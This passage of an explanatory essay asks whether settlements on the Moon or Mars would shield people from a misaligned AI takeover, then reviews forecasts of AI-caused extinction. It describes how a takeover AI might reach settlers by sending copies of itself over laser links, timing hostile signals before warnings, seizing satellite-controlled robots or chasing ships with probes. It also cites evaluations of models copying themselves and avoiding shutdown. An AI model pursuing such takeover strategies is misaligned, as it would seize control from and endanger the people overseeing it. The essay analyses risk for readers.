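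NASA has a slower schedule and a more modest aim. Osmonbekov reports that NASA intends to set up power, cargo transport and communications on the Moon between 2029 and 2032, and to make its outpost livable for astronauts only after that. In November 2026 it chose eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for up to $10 billion in delivery contracts. The outpost would be a base for research and for preparing longer journeys, and NASA would keep supplying it.

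Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, after thirteen suborbital tests, and came down north of Hawaii about three hours later (Spaceflight Now, *Starship returns to Earth*, 2026). SpaceX cut the flight short after an engine shut down early. On the next flight, on 13 November, the ship released 26 satellites in orbit, but the booster missed its planned return to the launch tower and splashed down in the sea (Xinhua, *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). The next day, the tower caught the returning ship for the first time, after a flight of 22.5 hours (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026).

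That is fast progress toward a ship that can land and fly again, which is essential to moving so much cargo. But none of the 15 flights went beyond Earth orbit, and none carried people. To get to the Moon or Mars, a Starship must first refill its tanks in orbit from other Starships. Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026) explains that this means docking two spacecraft and moving hundreds of tonnes of extremely cold fuel and oxygen between them. SpaceX had moved oxygen between tanks inside one ship, but by late August it had not attempted a transfer between two. The autumn flights didn't test this either, as each launched a single ship that came down within a day. In October, Jones's *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026) quoted the view that Starship "still has major capabilities to demonstrate" before it can do what its designers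 intend.

In July, Musk was still aiming to send the first materials to both the Moon and Mars before the end of 2026. Efficient routes to Mars open only about every 26 months. The current window is nearly over, and the next comes around the end of 2028.

### The earliest plausible date

Musk has given about 2036 as the date for a self-sufficient city on the Moon. On NASA's timetable, astronauts would by then have had a livable outpost for at most four years. SpaceX might well be faster than NASA, and could conceivably have hundreds of people on the Moon by that date. But they would still be using equipment from Earth that had not had time to wear out, and could get food from Earth if a harvest failed.

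If, optimistically, a few hundred people lived in one place by 2040, more than Salotti's minimum, their first vehicles would wear out by about 2050 and their solar cells by about 2055. If they had made their own replacements for both and farmed successfully throughout, they might be able to survive without Earth at a very basic level. Nobody would know whether the settlement could last beyond one generation until around 2065, when the first children born there would be having children of their own. On these assumptions, bare self-sufficiency is about 30 years away at the earliest. The turn to the Moon may bring the first settlement sooner, because the Moon is much nearer than Mars, but delay the first self-sufficient one, because the Moon has much less of what plants need.

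A settlement that also made its own chips and medicines would take much longer to build and would probably need far more people than Salotti's minimum. If each ship carried 100 passengers, which Salotti considers optimistic, moving a million people to Mars would take 10,000 ships. Sending them over 40 years would mean launching more than 500 ships at each opportunity to fly to Mars, not counting any needed for cargo.

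Capable robots could shorten all of this by mining and building around the clock, though settlers who relied on them would also be relying on AI. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AIs will be able to sustain themselves without any humans by 2036. If so, that would be about 20 years before the first settlers could become independent of Earth.

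## Whether distance would protect people beyond Earth

Settlers who could live without supplies from Earth would survive a takeover only if the AI could not reach them or had no reason to. Elon Musk learned in 2012 that at least one leading AI researcher expected AI to reach such settlers.

### What Hassabis told Musk

Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, at a conference that year, and Hassabis later visited his rocket factory. According to Time's *The Control Key* (2023), Musk told him there that rockets to Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might become superintelligent and decide to get rid of people. Soon afterwards, Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

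Other people tell the story differently. Fox News, citing Business Insider, reports that Hassabis said AI would go to Mars with the settlers and destroy their colony. In Maureen Dowd's 2017 account for Vanity Fair, Musk described Mars as a refuge from rogue AI, and Hassabis replied that AI would follow people there. The investor Peter Thiel, who told the story to The New York Times in 2025, thought Musk did not absorb the point until 2024.

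Distance can help protect settlers from an AI that has to follow them across space, but not from one that travels with them, which is already in the machines that make their air.

In 2018 Musk said a base on Mars would be more likely than one on the Moon to survive a war on Earth because it would be farther away. SpaceX's shift in focus to the Moon in February 2026 gives up most of that advantage, since Mars is 140 to 1,000 times as far from Earth as the Moon is.

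By December 2026 Musk was also talking about saving knowledge. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he told the American magazine Tablet that natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI threatened civilisation. He feared a new dark age like the one after the fall of Rome, when western Europe lost engineering skills such as building aqueducts. He proposed keeping copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. Perfil's *El curioso plan de Elon Musk para guardar todo el saber humano* (2026) describes using lasers to engrave tiny text on stone, which would last for thousands of years without electricity. The plan has no launch date or budget. The Ukrainian site Internetua adds that western Europe's decline did not end technical progress everywhere, and that future readers of any digital archive would need working equipment and instructions for using it.

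The people who most needed such an archive would have trouble reaching it. Survivors on Earth who had forgotten how to build aqueducts could not travel to the Moon to read the stones. Settlers living nearby could read them and radio the contents to Earth, if anyone there still had a receiver, but copies buried on several continents would be more useful after a war. After a full takeover, survivors might remember how to build an engine but have no way to stop the AI from taking it.

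Musk's hopes for AI don't depend on distance. In the edited Chinese translation of the interview published by Huxiu, he expects machine intelligence to exceed biological intelligence millions of times over or more. His favourite outcome is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines look after people. He also thinks people should remain as a last safeguard, because nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is.

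### Signals, ships and machines already there

An AI could reach a settlement by radio or laser long before it could send a ship.

| | Moon | Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a signal, one way | 1.3 seconds | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Usual time for a ship, one way | About 3 days | 6 to 9 months |
| Efficient departures | Frequent | Every 26 months |

The delay of up to 22 minutes would hardly slow an attack on a settlement's computers. The link's capacity would matter more if the AI tried to send a copy of itself. In 2024 NASA's Psyche spacecraft used a laser to send 25 million bits a second to Earth from about 225 million kilometres away, and Mars is sometimes closer than that. If an AI's files came to one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, an equally fast link from Earth would carry them in less than four days, and one 40 times faster would take a little over two hours. A town of several thousand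 people would probably want a fast link to receive medical advice, software and films from Earth.

A warning from Earth might not reach settlers in time for them to switch off their receivers, because it could travel no faster than a hostile signal from the AI. If the AI sent its first such signal at the moment it seized power, the signal would arrive together with the earliest possible warning. A careful AI would send it weeks earlier, while the settlers still had good reason to trust messages from Earth. A settlement could avoid this danger by never connecting its important computers to Earth's, but it would then have to do without remote repairs and updates even while nothing was wrong.

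A copy of the AI sent to Mars would also need computers powerful enough to run it. A village with a few simple computers might not be able to run a superintelligence, so it would be fairly safe from takeover by radio, but it would also have little chance of building a rival AI. A city with large data centres would be better able to defend itself but would have more computers for an attacker to seize.

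Current plans for space involve a lot of computing. In July, Zimmerman reported that SpaceX had applied to launch 100,000 satellites to provide computing power for billions of AI-powered devices on Earth and the Moon. Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, said nobody would put a highly capable AI in every robot if the robots could use central computers instead. A settlement that relied on this system would lose the use of its robots if the satellites stopped working, and an AI that took over the satellites could control the robots.

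This arrangement would work less well on Mars. A robot that had to wait for Earth's answer at every step would lose between 6 and 44 minutes each time, so Mars would need a capable AI of its own. That AI might, for example, help supply the settlers with oxygen. Fox News describes a study in which an AI-controlled robot chemist, without human help, used Martian ores to make catalysts for producing oxygen. If the AI on Mars were a copy of the one that later took over Earth, it would probably share that AI's goals. It might then take over the settlement on its own initiative, even if the settlers had cut every link with Earth.

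A settlement's AI from a different developer, with different training, would not necessarily join a takeover on Earth. It might defend the settlement or take it over for its own purposes. Mars would then be safer than Earth only if the settlers had chosen their AI better than people on Earth had, but they would probably have bought it from the same few companies.

The long journey between planets would hinder an AI's machines more than its messages. Even if a misaligned AI launched a ship at the first efficient opportunity, two years or more could pass before it arrived. An AI with enough fuel could leave at other times and travel faster, but it might spend its first years securing power plants and factories on Earth. The settlers could use this time to prepare, but the AI could also grow stronger. If its industry doubled every year, it would be four times as large after two years.

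### Outrunning a faster pursuer

People might try to solve the problem by going farther. Suppose a ship leaves the Solar System at a tenth of the speed of light, and 20 years later an AI sends a probe after it at half the speed of light. Call the ship's speed v, the probe's speed w and the ship's lead in years L. After t more years the probe has travelled wt and the ship v(L + t). The probe catches up when these are equal, which gives

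t = vL / (w − v) = (0.1 × 20) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 5 years

The ship would be 2.5 light years from Earth by then. The nearest star after the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is about 4.25 light years away.

Other speeds give very different results with the same 20-year lead.

| Speed of the ship | Distance when the probe leaves | Time until the probe catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 17 kilometres a second, like Voyager 1 | 72 times the distance from Earth to the Sun | 20 hours |
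| 1% of light speed | 0.2 light years | 5 months |
| 10% of light speed | 2 light years | 5 years |
| 40% of light speed | 8 light years | 80 years |
| 49% of light speed | 9.8 light years | 980 years |

A head start does almost nothing for a ship that is much slower than its pursuer, though it helps a great deal if the ship is nearly as fast. Voyager 1 is leaving the Solar System faster than anything else people have built, and no crew has ever travelled at even 12 kilometres a second. A pursuer at a tenth of light speed would travel at 30,000 kilometres a second.

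The ship in the example would take 42.5 years to reach Proxima Centauri and the probe would take 8.5, so the ship would need a lead of more than 34 years to arrive first. A lead of 50 years would give the people on board only 16 years to make a home from whatever they found there and prepare for the probe.

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out how easily a civilisation could settle the universe with such probes. They wanted to know why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations. In their plan, machines take the planet Mercury apart over about three decades and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. Electromagnetic launchers then fire small probes at other galaxies. Each probe that arrives uses local material to build more.

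The title refers to the energy needed for the launches, which is about what the Sun gives off in six hours. The probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light. At 99%, they could reach about 4 billion, because the expansion of the universe would have carried fewer galaxies out of range.

Nobody has built a probe that can copy itself, or a launcher anything like the ones in this plan. Armstrong and Sandberg designed it for a civilisation with highly capable automation, and an AI in control of Earth might take decades or centuries to get that far. But it would have ample energy to pursue one ship long before then. A one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light has about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ joules of kinetic energy, as much as humanity's energy supply now provides in eight days. An AI whose industry used as much power as Earth absorbs from sunlight would use that much in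 two minutes. Losses in the launcher and slowing the probe down would raise the energy needed several times.

These calculations assume that the AI knows where the ship is. In deep space, a ship with its engines off might be hard to see. A ship whose crew of 150 grew food under lamps might give off 6 megawatts of heat, far too little for present telescopes to detect from 2 light years away. If the ship changed course after everyone stopped watching it, the AI would have an enormous volume of space to search.

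Starting and stopping would be much more conspicuous. A 10,000-tonne ship at a tenth of light speed carries about 4.5 × 10²¹ joules of kinetic energy. If its engines brought it to a stop over a year, they would have to release at least 140 terawatts on average, about seven times humanity's present energy supply. They would have released at least as much energy while accelerating. The AI could also look up the ship's planned destination in old mission records. The safest ship would therefore never stop, so it would have to support its passengers and their descendants indefinitely.

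### When an AI might leave a settlement alone

Some supporters of space settlement find it reassuring that an AI might leave a settlement alone even if it could reach it. The AI might care only about Earth, for example because its developers had trained it to protect the environment there. But even an AI that only wanted to keep one button on Earth pressed would have a reason to stop people on Mars from returning and releasing the button. One sceptic asked why an AI would be any more likely to overlook people on Mars than people dressed in green.

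The comparison with green clothes is a little unfair. An AI that could kill people in red clothes could kill people in green ones with the same tools, but it would need additional tools to reach Mars. Any AI that can threaten Mars can probably threaten Earth too, but some can threaten only Earth. A settlement must therefore reduce the risk somewhat, and the argument is about how much. Supporters have described four situations in which a settlement might make a difference.

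A war might damage the AI so badly that it couldn't reach space until it recovered. If the war reduced its industry to a thousandth of its former size, the AI would need ten years to rebuild if output doubled every year, or 350 years if output grew 2% a year. This could give the settlers a useful delay, especially against a weak AI that still had human enemies. But the delay would protect them only if the AI couldn't launch ships or take control of the settlement's computers, and if they could survive without supplies from Earth for the whole time.

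Humanity and the AI might also destroy each other on Earth. For example, the AI might attack before it could run without human maintenance, or a bug might cause it to fail later, perhaps while it was changing its own code. A settlement seems most likely to help in this situation, because nothing would remain to pursue the settlers.

Musk's idea that people should serve as a last safeguard for digital intelligence fits this situation, though he doesn't seem to have had a hostile AI in mind. An AI that doubted its own reliability might want to keep some people as a spare intelligence. Storing copies of itself on several planets would probably be simpler, and the copies would be more likely to share its goals. But the copies might all have a fault that people would not share.

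If the AI and most of humanity died, groups in remote places on Earth might survive, as might settlers in space. A space settlement would then make a difference only if it had skills and equipment that the survivors on Earth lacked, or if nobody on Earth could live through what followed. The long-lasting heating in the RAND study would be an example of the second case, and a self-sufficient settlement on Mars could wait it out.

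The cost of attacking the settlement might also deter the AI, but only if the settlers had almost no chance of overthrowing it. Suppose an attack cost $10 billion and the AI ran an economy the size of today's, which produces about $120 trillion a year. The attack would use about one part in 12,000 of a year's output. If the AI stood to lose only a year's output, it would leave the settlers alone only if their chance of ever overthrowing it was below one in 12,000. If it stood to lose centuries of output, their chance would have to be far lower.

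A dome of 110 people who couldn't make a computer might be harmless to the AI. Like an uncontacted people on Earth, they would then be safe from deliberate attack, but the AI might still want the planet's metal. A city of a million with its own chip factories would be a serious threat and an early target. The AI might also give little weight to the distant future. If it valued each year 10% less than the year before, a danger 50 years away would count for about a two-hundredth as much as the same danger today. Such an AI might ignore the settlers for a long time, until they became strong enough to threaten it soon.

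Finally, the settlers might use the time before an attack to prepare a defence, perhaps even building their own AI to protect them. They would have to align it with fewer people and computers than the developers who had failed to align theirs on Earth. A settlement might conceivably do better if it had been more patient, or if people had learned from the takeover what went wrong. But the AI on Earth would gain strength in the meantime, and it would have no reason to delay an attack once it had evidence that the settlers were building a rival. This is the least likely of the four situations, though it is the only one in which settlers might take power back from an AI that was still working.

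It seems unlikely that developers would control advanced AIs well enough to keep them off Mars but not well enough to protect people in, say, Australia. A firm rule against going to Mars would be about as difficult to instil as a firm rule against harming Australians, and developers would have much more reason to work on the rule about Australians.

### Settlement as insurance against other disasters

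Many people who want to settle Mars as protection against other disasters accept that it would do little against a superintelligence. Much of the dispute about settlement is therefore between people who agree on this point, and concerns asteroids, pandemics and war.

The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb defends space settlement in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019) against Ian Stoner's argument that people have a duty not to spoil Mars for science and no reason strong enough to override it. Gottlieb replies that protecting humanity from extinction could be such a reason. The astronomer Milan Ćirković goes further in the title of a 2019 paper, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. That is hard to deny on a long enough timescale, because the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but it is a weaker reason to hurry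 this century.

The case for insurance depends on the two planets not failing together. Let c be the chance of a disaster that kills everyone wherever they live, p the chance that some other disaster kills everyone on Earth, and q the chance that the settlement fails as well if that happens. The chance of extinction is

c + (1 − c) × p × q

Suppose, with invented figures for one century, that c is 10%, nearly all of it from AI, and p is 2%. Without a settlement, q is 1 and the total is 11.8%. A settlement with an 80% chance of surviving Earth's loss would lower q to 0.2 and the total to about 10.4%, removing most of the risk that a settlement can affect. Even a perfectly reliable settlement could not bring the total below 10%, because it would not reduce c.

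A settlement could also add dangers. In *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018), the philosopher Phil Torres argues that people who spread through space would come to differ so much in their bodies, cultures and political systems that they had little reason to trust one another. No central government could keep the peace, because its messages and forces would take too long to arrive. Each society might then attack first for fear that another would. Torres concludes that humanity should delay settling space, or perhaps never do it. The political scientist Daniel Deudney similarly argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely.

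With the figures above, a settlement would do more harm than good if it created even a 2% chance of a war that killed everyone on both worlds. The total risk of extinction would rise to about 12.2%, slightly more than if nobody had left Earth.

In a paper replying to Torres, Ćirković accepts that anyone planning humanity's future in space should take the risk of great suffering seriously, but he finds Torres's picture of endless conflict unpersuasive. He worries more that people will believe it and delay settlement too long.

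The fear of a first strike seems weaker between Earth and Mars than between distant star systems. A missile can cross a continent in about half an hour, but ships take months to travel between the planets, so neither side could easily surprise the other. Governments at war on Earth would have more urgent targets than a neutral town on Mars. But a society that can move 80,000 people to Mars can probably also send enough machines there to kill the settlers. Faster ships would shorten the warning, which might give societies with similar weapons on the two planets more reason to fear each other.

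Settlement could also make an AI takeover more likely. If governments on Earth agreed to slow down AI development, they could not easily inspect a data centre on Mars, and a developer who disliked the agreement might move there. A settlement in a dangerous environment would also have strong reasons to rely on more capable AI. However, the danger depends more on how many people work on advanced AI than on how many places they work in. A small settlement that imported its chips would add very little to the danger, and Earth could stop sending them.

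Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes a simpler objection. He accepts that a Mars colony could help in many disasters, but says people could get something similarly valuable on Earth for a fraction of the price and difficulty. After a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, Earth would almost certainly still have more breathable air, more accessible water and better soil than Mars. If people could build a self-sufficient settlement on Mars, they could put the same equipment under Iceland or New Zealand, where they would also have normal gravity.

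Launch alone could make a settlement on Mars cost several times as much as a shelter on Earth. Internetua cites an estimate by Alexander Wyglinski, a professor of electrical engineering, that putting one tonne of equipment into space might cost more than $900,000. If each of 150 settlers needed 100 tonnes of buildings, machines and stores, launching it all would cost over $13 billion, not including the journey on to Mars. Jebari's underground village for the same number of people would cost about $2 billion in total.

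Mars does have some advantages over a shelter on Earth. Frightened people could not break into a Mars settlement, and a journey of several months would reveal most infections before a ship landed. An underground shelter might also attract attackers in a war because soldiers could use it. With enough nuclear power, people can live in extreme cold more easily than in extreme heat, so Mars would be the better refuge if Earth's surface became too hot to live on for centuries.

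Mars compares less favourably with Earth if the AI is looking for people. A few dozen people in a forest or a cave might escape its notice for a while, especially if there were no record of them. A settlement on Mars would be public knowledge, and its greenhouses, reactors and landing sites would be visible from orbit. The distance would delay an attack by months or years, but the settlers would have almost no chance of hiding.

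## Forecasts and surveys of extinction and survival

Most surveys of what informed people expect from advanced AI concern extinction or takeover, and hardly any cover the people who might survive a takeover.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. Some of the 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. Forecasts on AI came from 88 superforecasters and about 30 specialists. Participants argued in teams, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations.

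For dates after 2030, the tournament's organisers used "reciprocal scoring", because they could not reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction and other results might not be known until 2100. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately scored highest.

This method rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, which may all be wrong. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at it also make better short-range predictions, but nobody knows whether that holds over 80 years. The superforecasters in the top fifth by this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting one another's answers. This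 may be because they are a small community who often discuss forecasts.

The table gives the median forecasts, meaning that half the group gave a higher figure and half a lower one.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
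| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Four months of discussion hardly changed the participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were partly looking for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which is easier when nobody will check the forecast. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

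### Dividing one forecast by the other

For 2100, the superforecasters' figure for near-extinction is about 0.18 of their figure for catastrophe (0.38 divided by 2.13). The AI experts' ratio is 0.25 (3 divided by 12). These ratios don't measure the chance that an AI takeover would kill nearly everyone, even though the experts' ratio matches Greenblatt's estimate of about 25% for extinction after a takeover.

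One problem with these ratios is that they divide one median by another. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 10%, and the chance of near-extinction at 0.9%, 0.1% and 0.2%. The medians are 2% and 0.2%, which gives a ratio of 0.1. But the forecasters' own ratios are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.02, so none of them believes that a catastrophe would have a 10% chance of ending in near-extinction.

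The other problem is that a catastrophe and a takeover are different events. If 40 of 100 takeovers killed more than 10% of people, and ten of those 40 left fewer than 5,000 alive, the ratio would be ten in 40, or 25%, but the chance of near-extinction after a takeover would be only 10%. Adding 160 catastrophes in which terrorists misuse AI, or an AI fails by accident, and at least 5,000 people survive would lower the ratio to ten in 200, or 5%, without making takeovers any less deadly. The ratio can therefore be higher or lower than the chance of near-extinction after a takeover.

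The ratios are more useful for comparing dangers. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters gave a 4% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of near-extinction, a ratio of about 0.02, compared with 0.18 for AI. They apparently thought an AI catastrophe was much more likely than a nuclear one to leave almost nobody alive. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 blog post *The Extinction Tournament* suggests this may be because AI can deliberately hunt down survivors. The ratio for AI also rises from 0.01 for 2030 to 0.04 for 2050 and 0.18 for 2100, which would fit if the forecasters thought later AIs would be better able to reach everyone.

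### Why forecasters expected some people to survive

Hadshar quotes written explanations in which teams argued that killing nearly everyone would be too difficult. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes have about ten thousand members, twice the number needed to avoid "extinction" in the tournament. Another discussed the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The team thought that even this AI would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for people to use as material, and that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would see little threat in those places.

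A third team argued that an AI would have no reason to exterminate the world's raccoons or to track down people living tribal lives in Papua New Guinea. In the team's view, only a small part of humanity would be the AI's rivals. Some other forecasters expected people to fight back, since several countries have armed forces spread around the world and under the sea. Others thought an AI would find more resources in space.

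Forecasters on the other side replied that people could die without anyone hunting them, from the side effects of an AI's industry or in a war between several AIs. Some added that an AI could develop technologies nobody has thought of yet, so remote places might not stay hard to reach.

The raccoon argument is a good reason to doubt deliberate extermination, but not to doubt extinction as a side effect. An AI whose industry overheated the Earth would kill both humans and raccoons. How soon this happened would depend on how quickly that industry grew, so someone who expected slow growth could give a very low chance of extinction by 2100 and still expect nobody to be alive in 2500.

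### If advanced AI arrives by 2070

Someone might give a low forecast because they think people would survive advanced AI, or only because they think it will come late. To separate these reasons, the organisers later asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that changed the world about as much.

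| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The first row differs from the main results because it covers only the people who answered the later survey. The question about AGI, as Hadshar quotes it, didn't require that AI cause the extinction. That wording probably explains little of the increase, because the superforecasters' separate figures for nuclear war, disease and natural disasters add up to about 0.1%.

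The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled but was still only 1%. Most of them gave low estimates because they thought that people would probably control AGI, or that enough people would survive if they didn't, not because they thought AGI would never be built. Their estimate then tripled when the deadline moved to 2200, while the experts' barely changed. Some superforecasters may have thought that AI would take longer to become dangerous, or that people would take longer to die out.

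### Predictions that have come due

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers check short-term forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

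There is only weak evidence that the experts are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The institute found practically no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, so someone who badly misjudged when an AI would win a mathematics medal could still be right about whether an AI would search the Sahara for survivors.

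But for anyone whom faster progress has led to expect AGI well before 2070, the tournament forecasts that assumed AGI by then (1% and 6%) are more relevant than the headline figures.

The participants' expertise is also in some doubt. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the participants he dealt with, and thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. After reading the results, the blog's author lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20 and 25%, which was still several times the experts' figure.

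### Sceptics and worried experts

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up experiment that the institute ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, began with a median estimate of 0.10% for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Eleven worried experts began with a median of 25%. After eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the sceptics' median was 0.12% and the worried experts' was 20%.

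The worried group and the sceptics understood each other well enough to summarise the opposing arguments. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of the mental tasks that matter to the economy. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

One of the main disagreements Rosenberg and colleagues identified was whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI. The sceptics' doubts about extinction therefore depended partly on the obstacles that the RAND team examined.

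The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. The last two outcomes could leave millions or billions of people alive, so the groups may still disagree about extinction.

The study's definition of existential catastrophe also affected its results for 2100. One reader pointed out that it required the population or the economy to collapse. The reader expected a typical takeover to produce a booming economy and leave some people alive. Such a takeover might permanently end human control without counting as a catastrophe in the study.

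The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that might narrow the gap between the groups' estimates. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the tournament's co-author describes one of the best candidates, a finding by an independent evaluator such as METR that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The participants expected even the most informative question to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

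### A poll about a hostile superintelligence

In 2023 a blogger used a series of Twitter polls to find out which part of the extinction scenario people doubt. The blogger asked readers to imagine a superintelligence that was loose on the internet and wanted everyone dead. It was much faster than people and could copy itself, but could not make itself smarter or invent fundamentally new technology. The blogger divided its plan into ten steps and asked whether each would work if the earlier ones had.

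In the final poll, which covered the whole plan, about 34% of voters thought the AI was more likely than not to succeed and 49% thought it wasn't. Stopping others from building a rival superintelligence was one of the steps they doubted most. About a third doubted that the AI could complete the last step, killing everyone, even if it still wanted to, already controlled the world and had automated all the industry it needed.

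These voters may have been thinking of people in caves and bunkers. But many of them had probably rejected the scenario much earlier, because mostly the same 30% or so seem to have doubted each of the last five steps. The voters were also followers of the blogger, so the poll is weak evidence of what the public or experts believe.

The blogger thought a few survivors would make no difference, because they couldn't rebuild while a hostile AI was in control. This reasoning doesn't apply if the AI later fails.

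### Newer surveys of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel answered questions in May and June of that year about the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 5% and 10% if by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

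Even assuming rapid progress, the panel's experts were therefore no more worried than the tournament's AI experts, who in 2022 gave 12% by 2100 without that assumption. The two groups were different people, so this doesn't show that anyone became less worried. The smallest catastrophe that met the definition would leave about 7.2 billion people alive.

Other surveys use much lower thresholds. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's answers. The 272 participants gave chances of more than 10% for "catastrophic" outcomes if AI development continued as usual. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused at least one million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. A disaster that killed a million people would leave nearly 99.99% of humanity alive.

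In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25%, and an average of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Most of them had chosen to work on these dangers, so one would expect high estimates. Their answers also combine extinction and disempowerment, the two outcomes that matter most here. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone could have given the same estimate as someone who expected it to rule over eight billion healthy people.

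### Christiano on takeover and Hubinger on extinction

Two statements from late 2026 show how easily people can confuse these outcomes. In November, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his explanation that AI systems would make the important decisions on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

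A week later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and would be significantly above 10% if developers continued without precautions that slowed them down. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

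These are estimates of losing control, and Christiano didn't give a number for the deaths that might follow. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if they couldn't keep their environment habitable. But he said that a takeover would end human self-determination "even if we don't die".

In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10% (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). He considered the risk from existing models low and was worried about more capable ones. Read literally, Hubinger's prediction would be false if a few hundred people survived in Antarctica, but their survival would not contradict Christiano's.

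The subheading of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", goes further than the statements the article quotes. Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Such an accident could be more likely than heart disease, cancer or any other single cause and still not be probable.

Christiano's and Hubinger's figures could be consistent. If the chance of a takeover were 50%, as Christiano estimates, and the chance of extinction after one were 25%, as Greenblatt estimates, the chance of extinction would be 12.5%, a little above Hubinger's 10%. But this calculation combines three people's guesses, which may not be comparable. Christiano's estimate covers three years of unrestrained development and Hubinger's covers ten years, and Hubinger may have a very different view of how often a takeover would kill everyone.

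### What the numbers are worth

Individual estimates vary so much that an average would mean little. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of "doom" that include 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, while Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone giving such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

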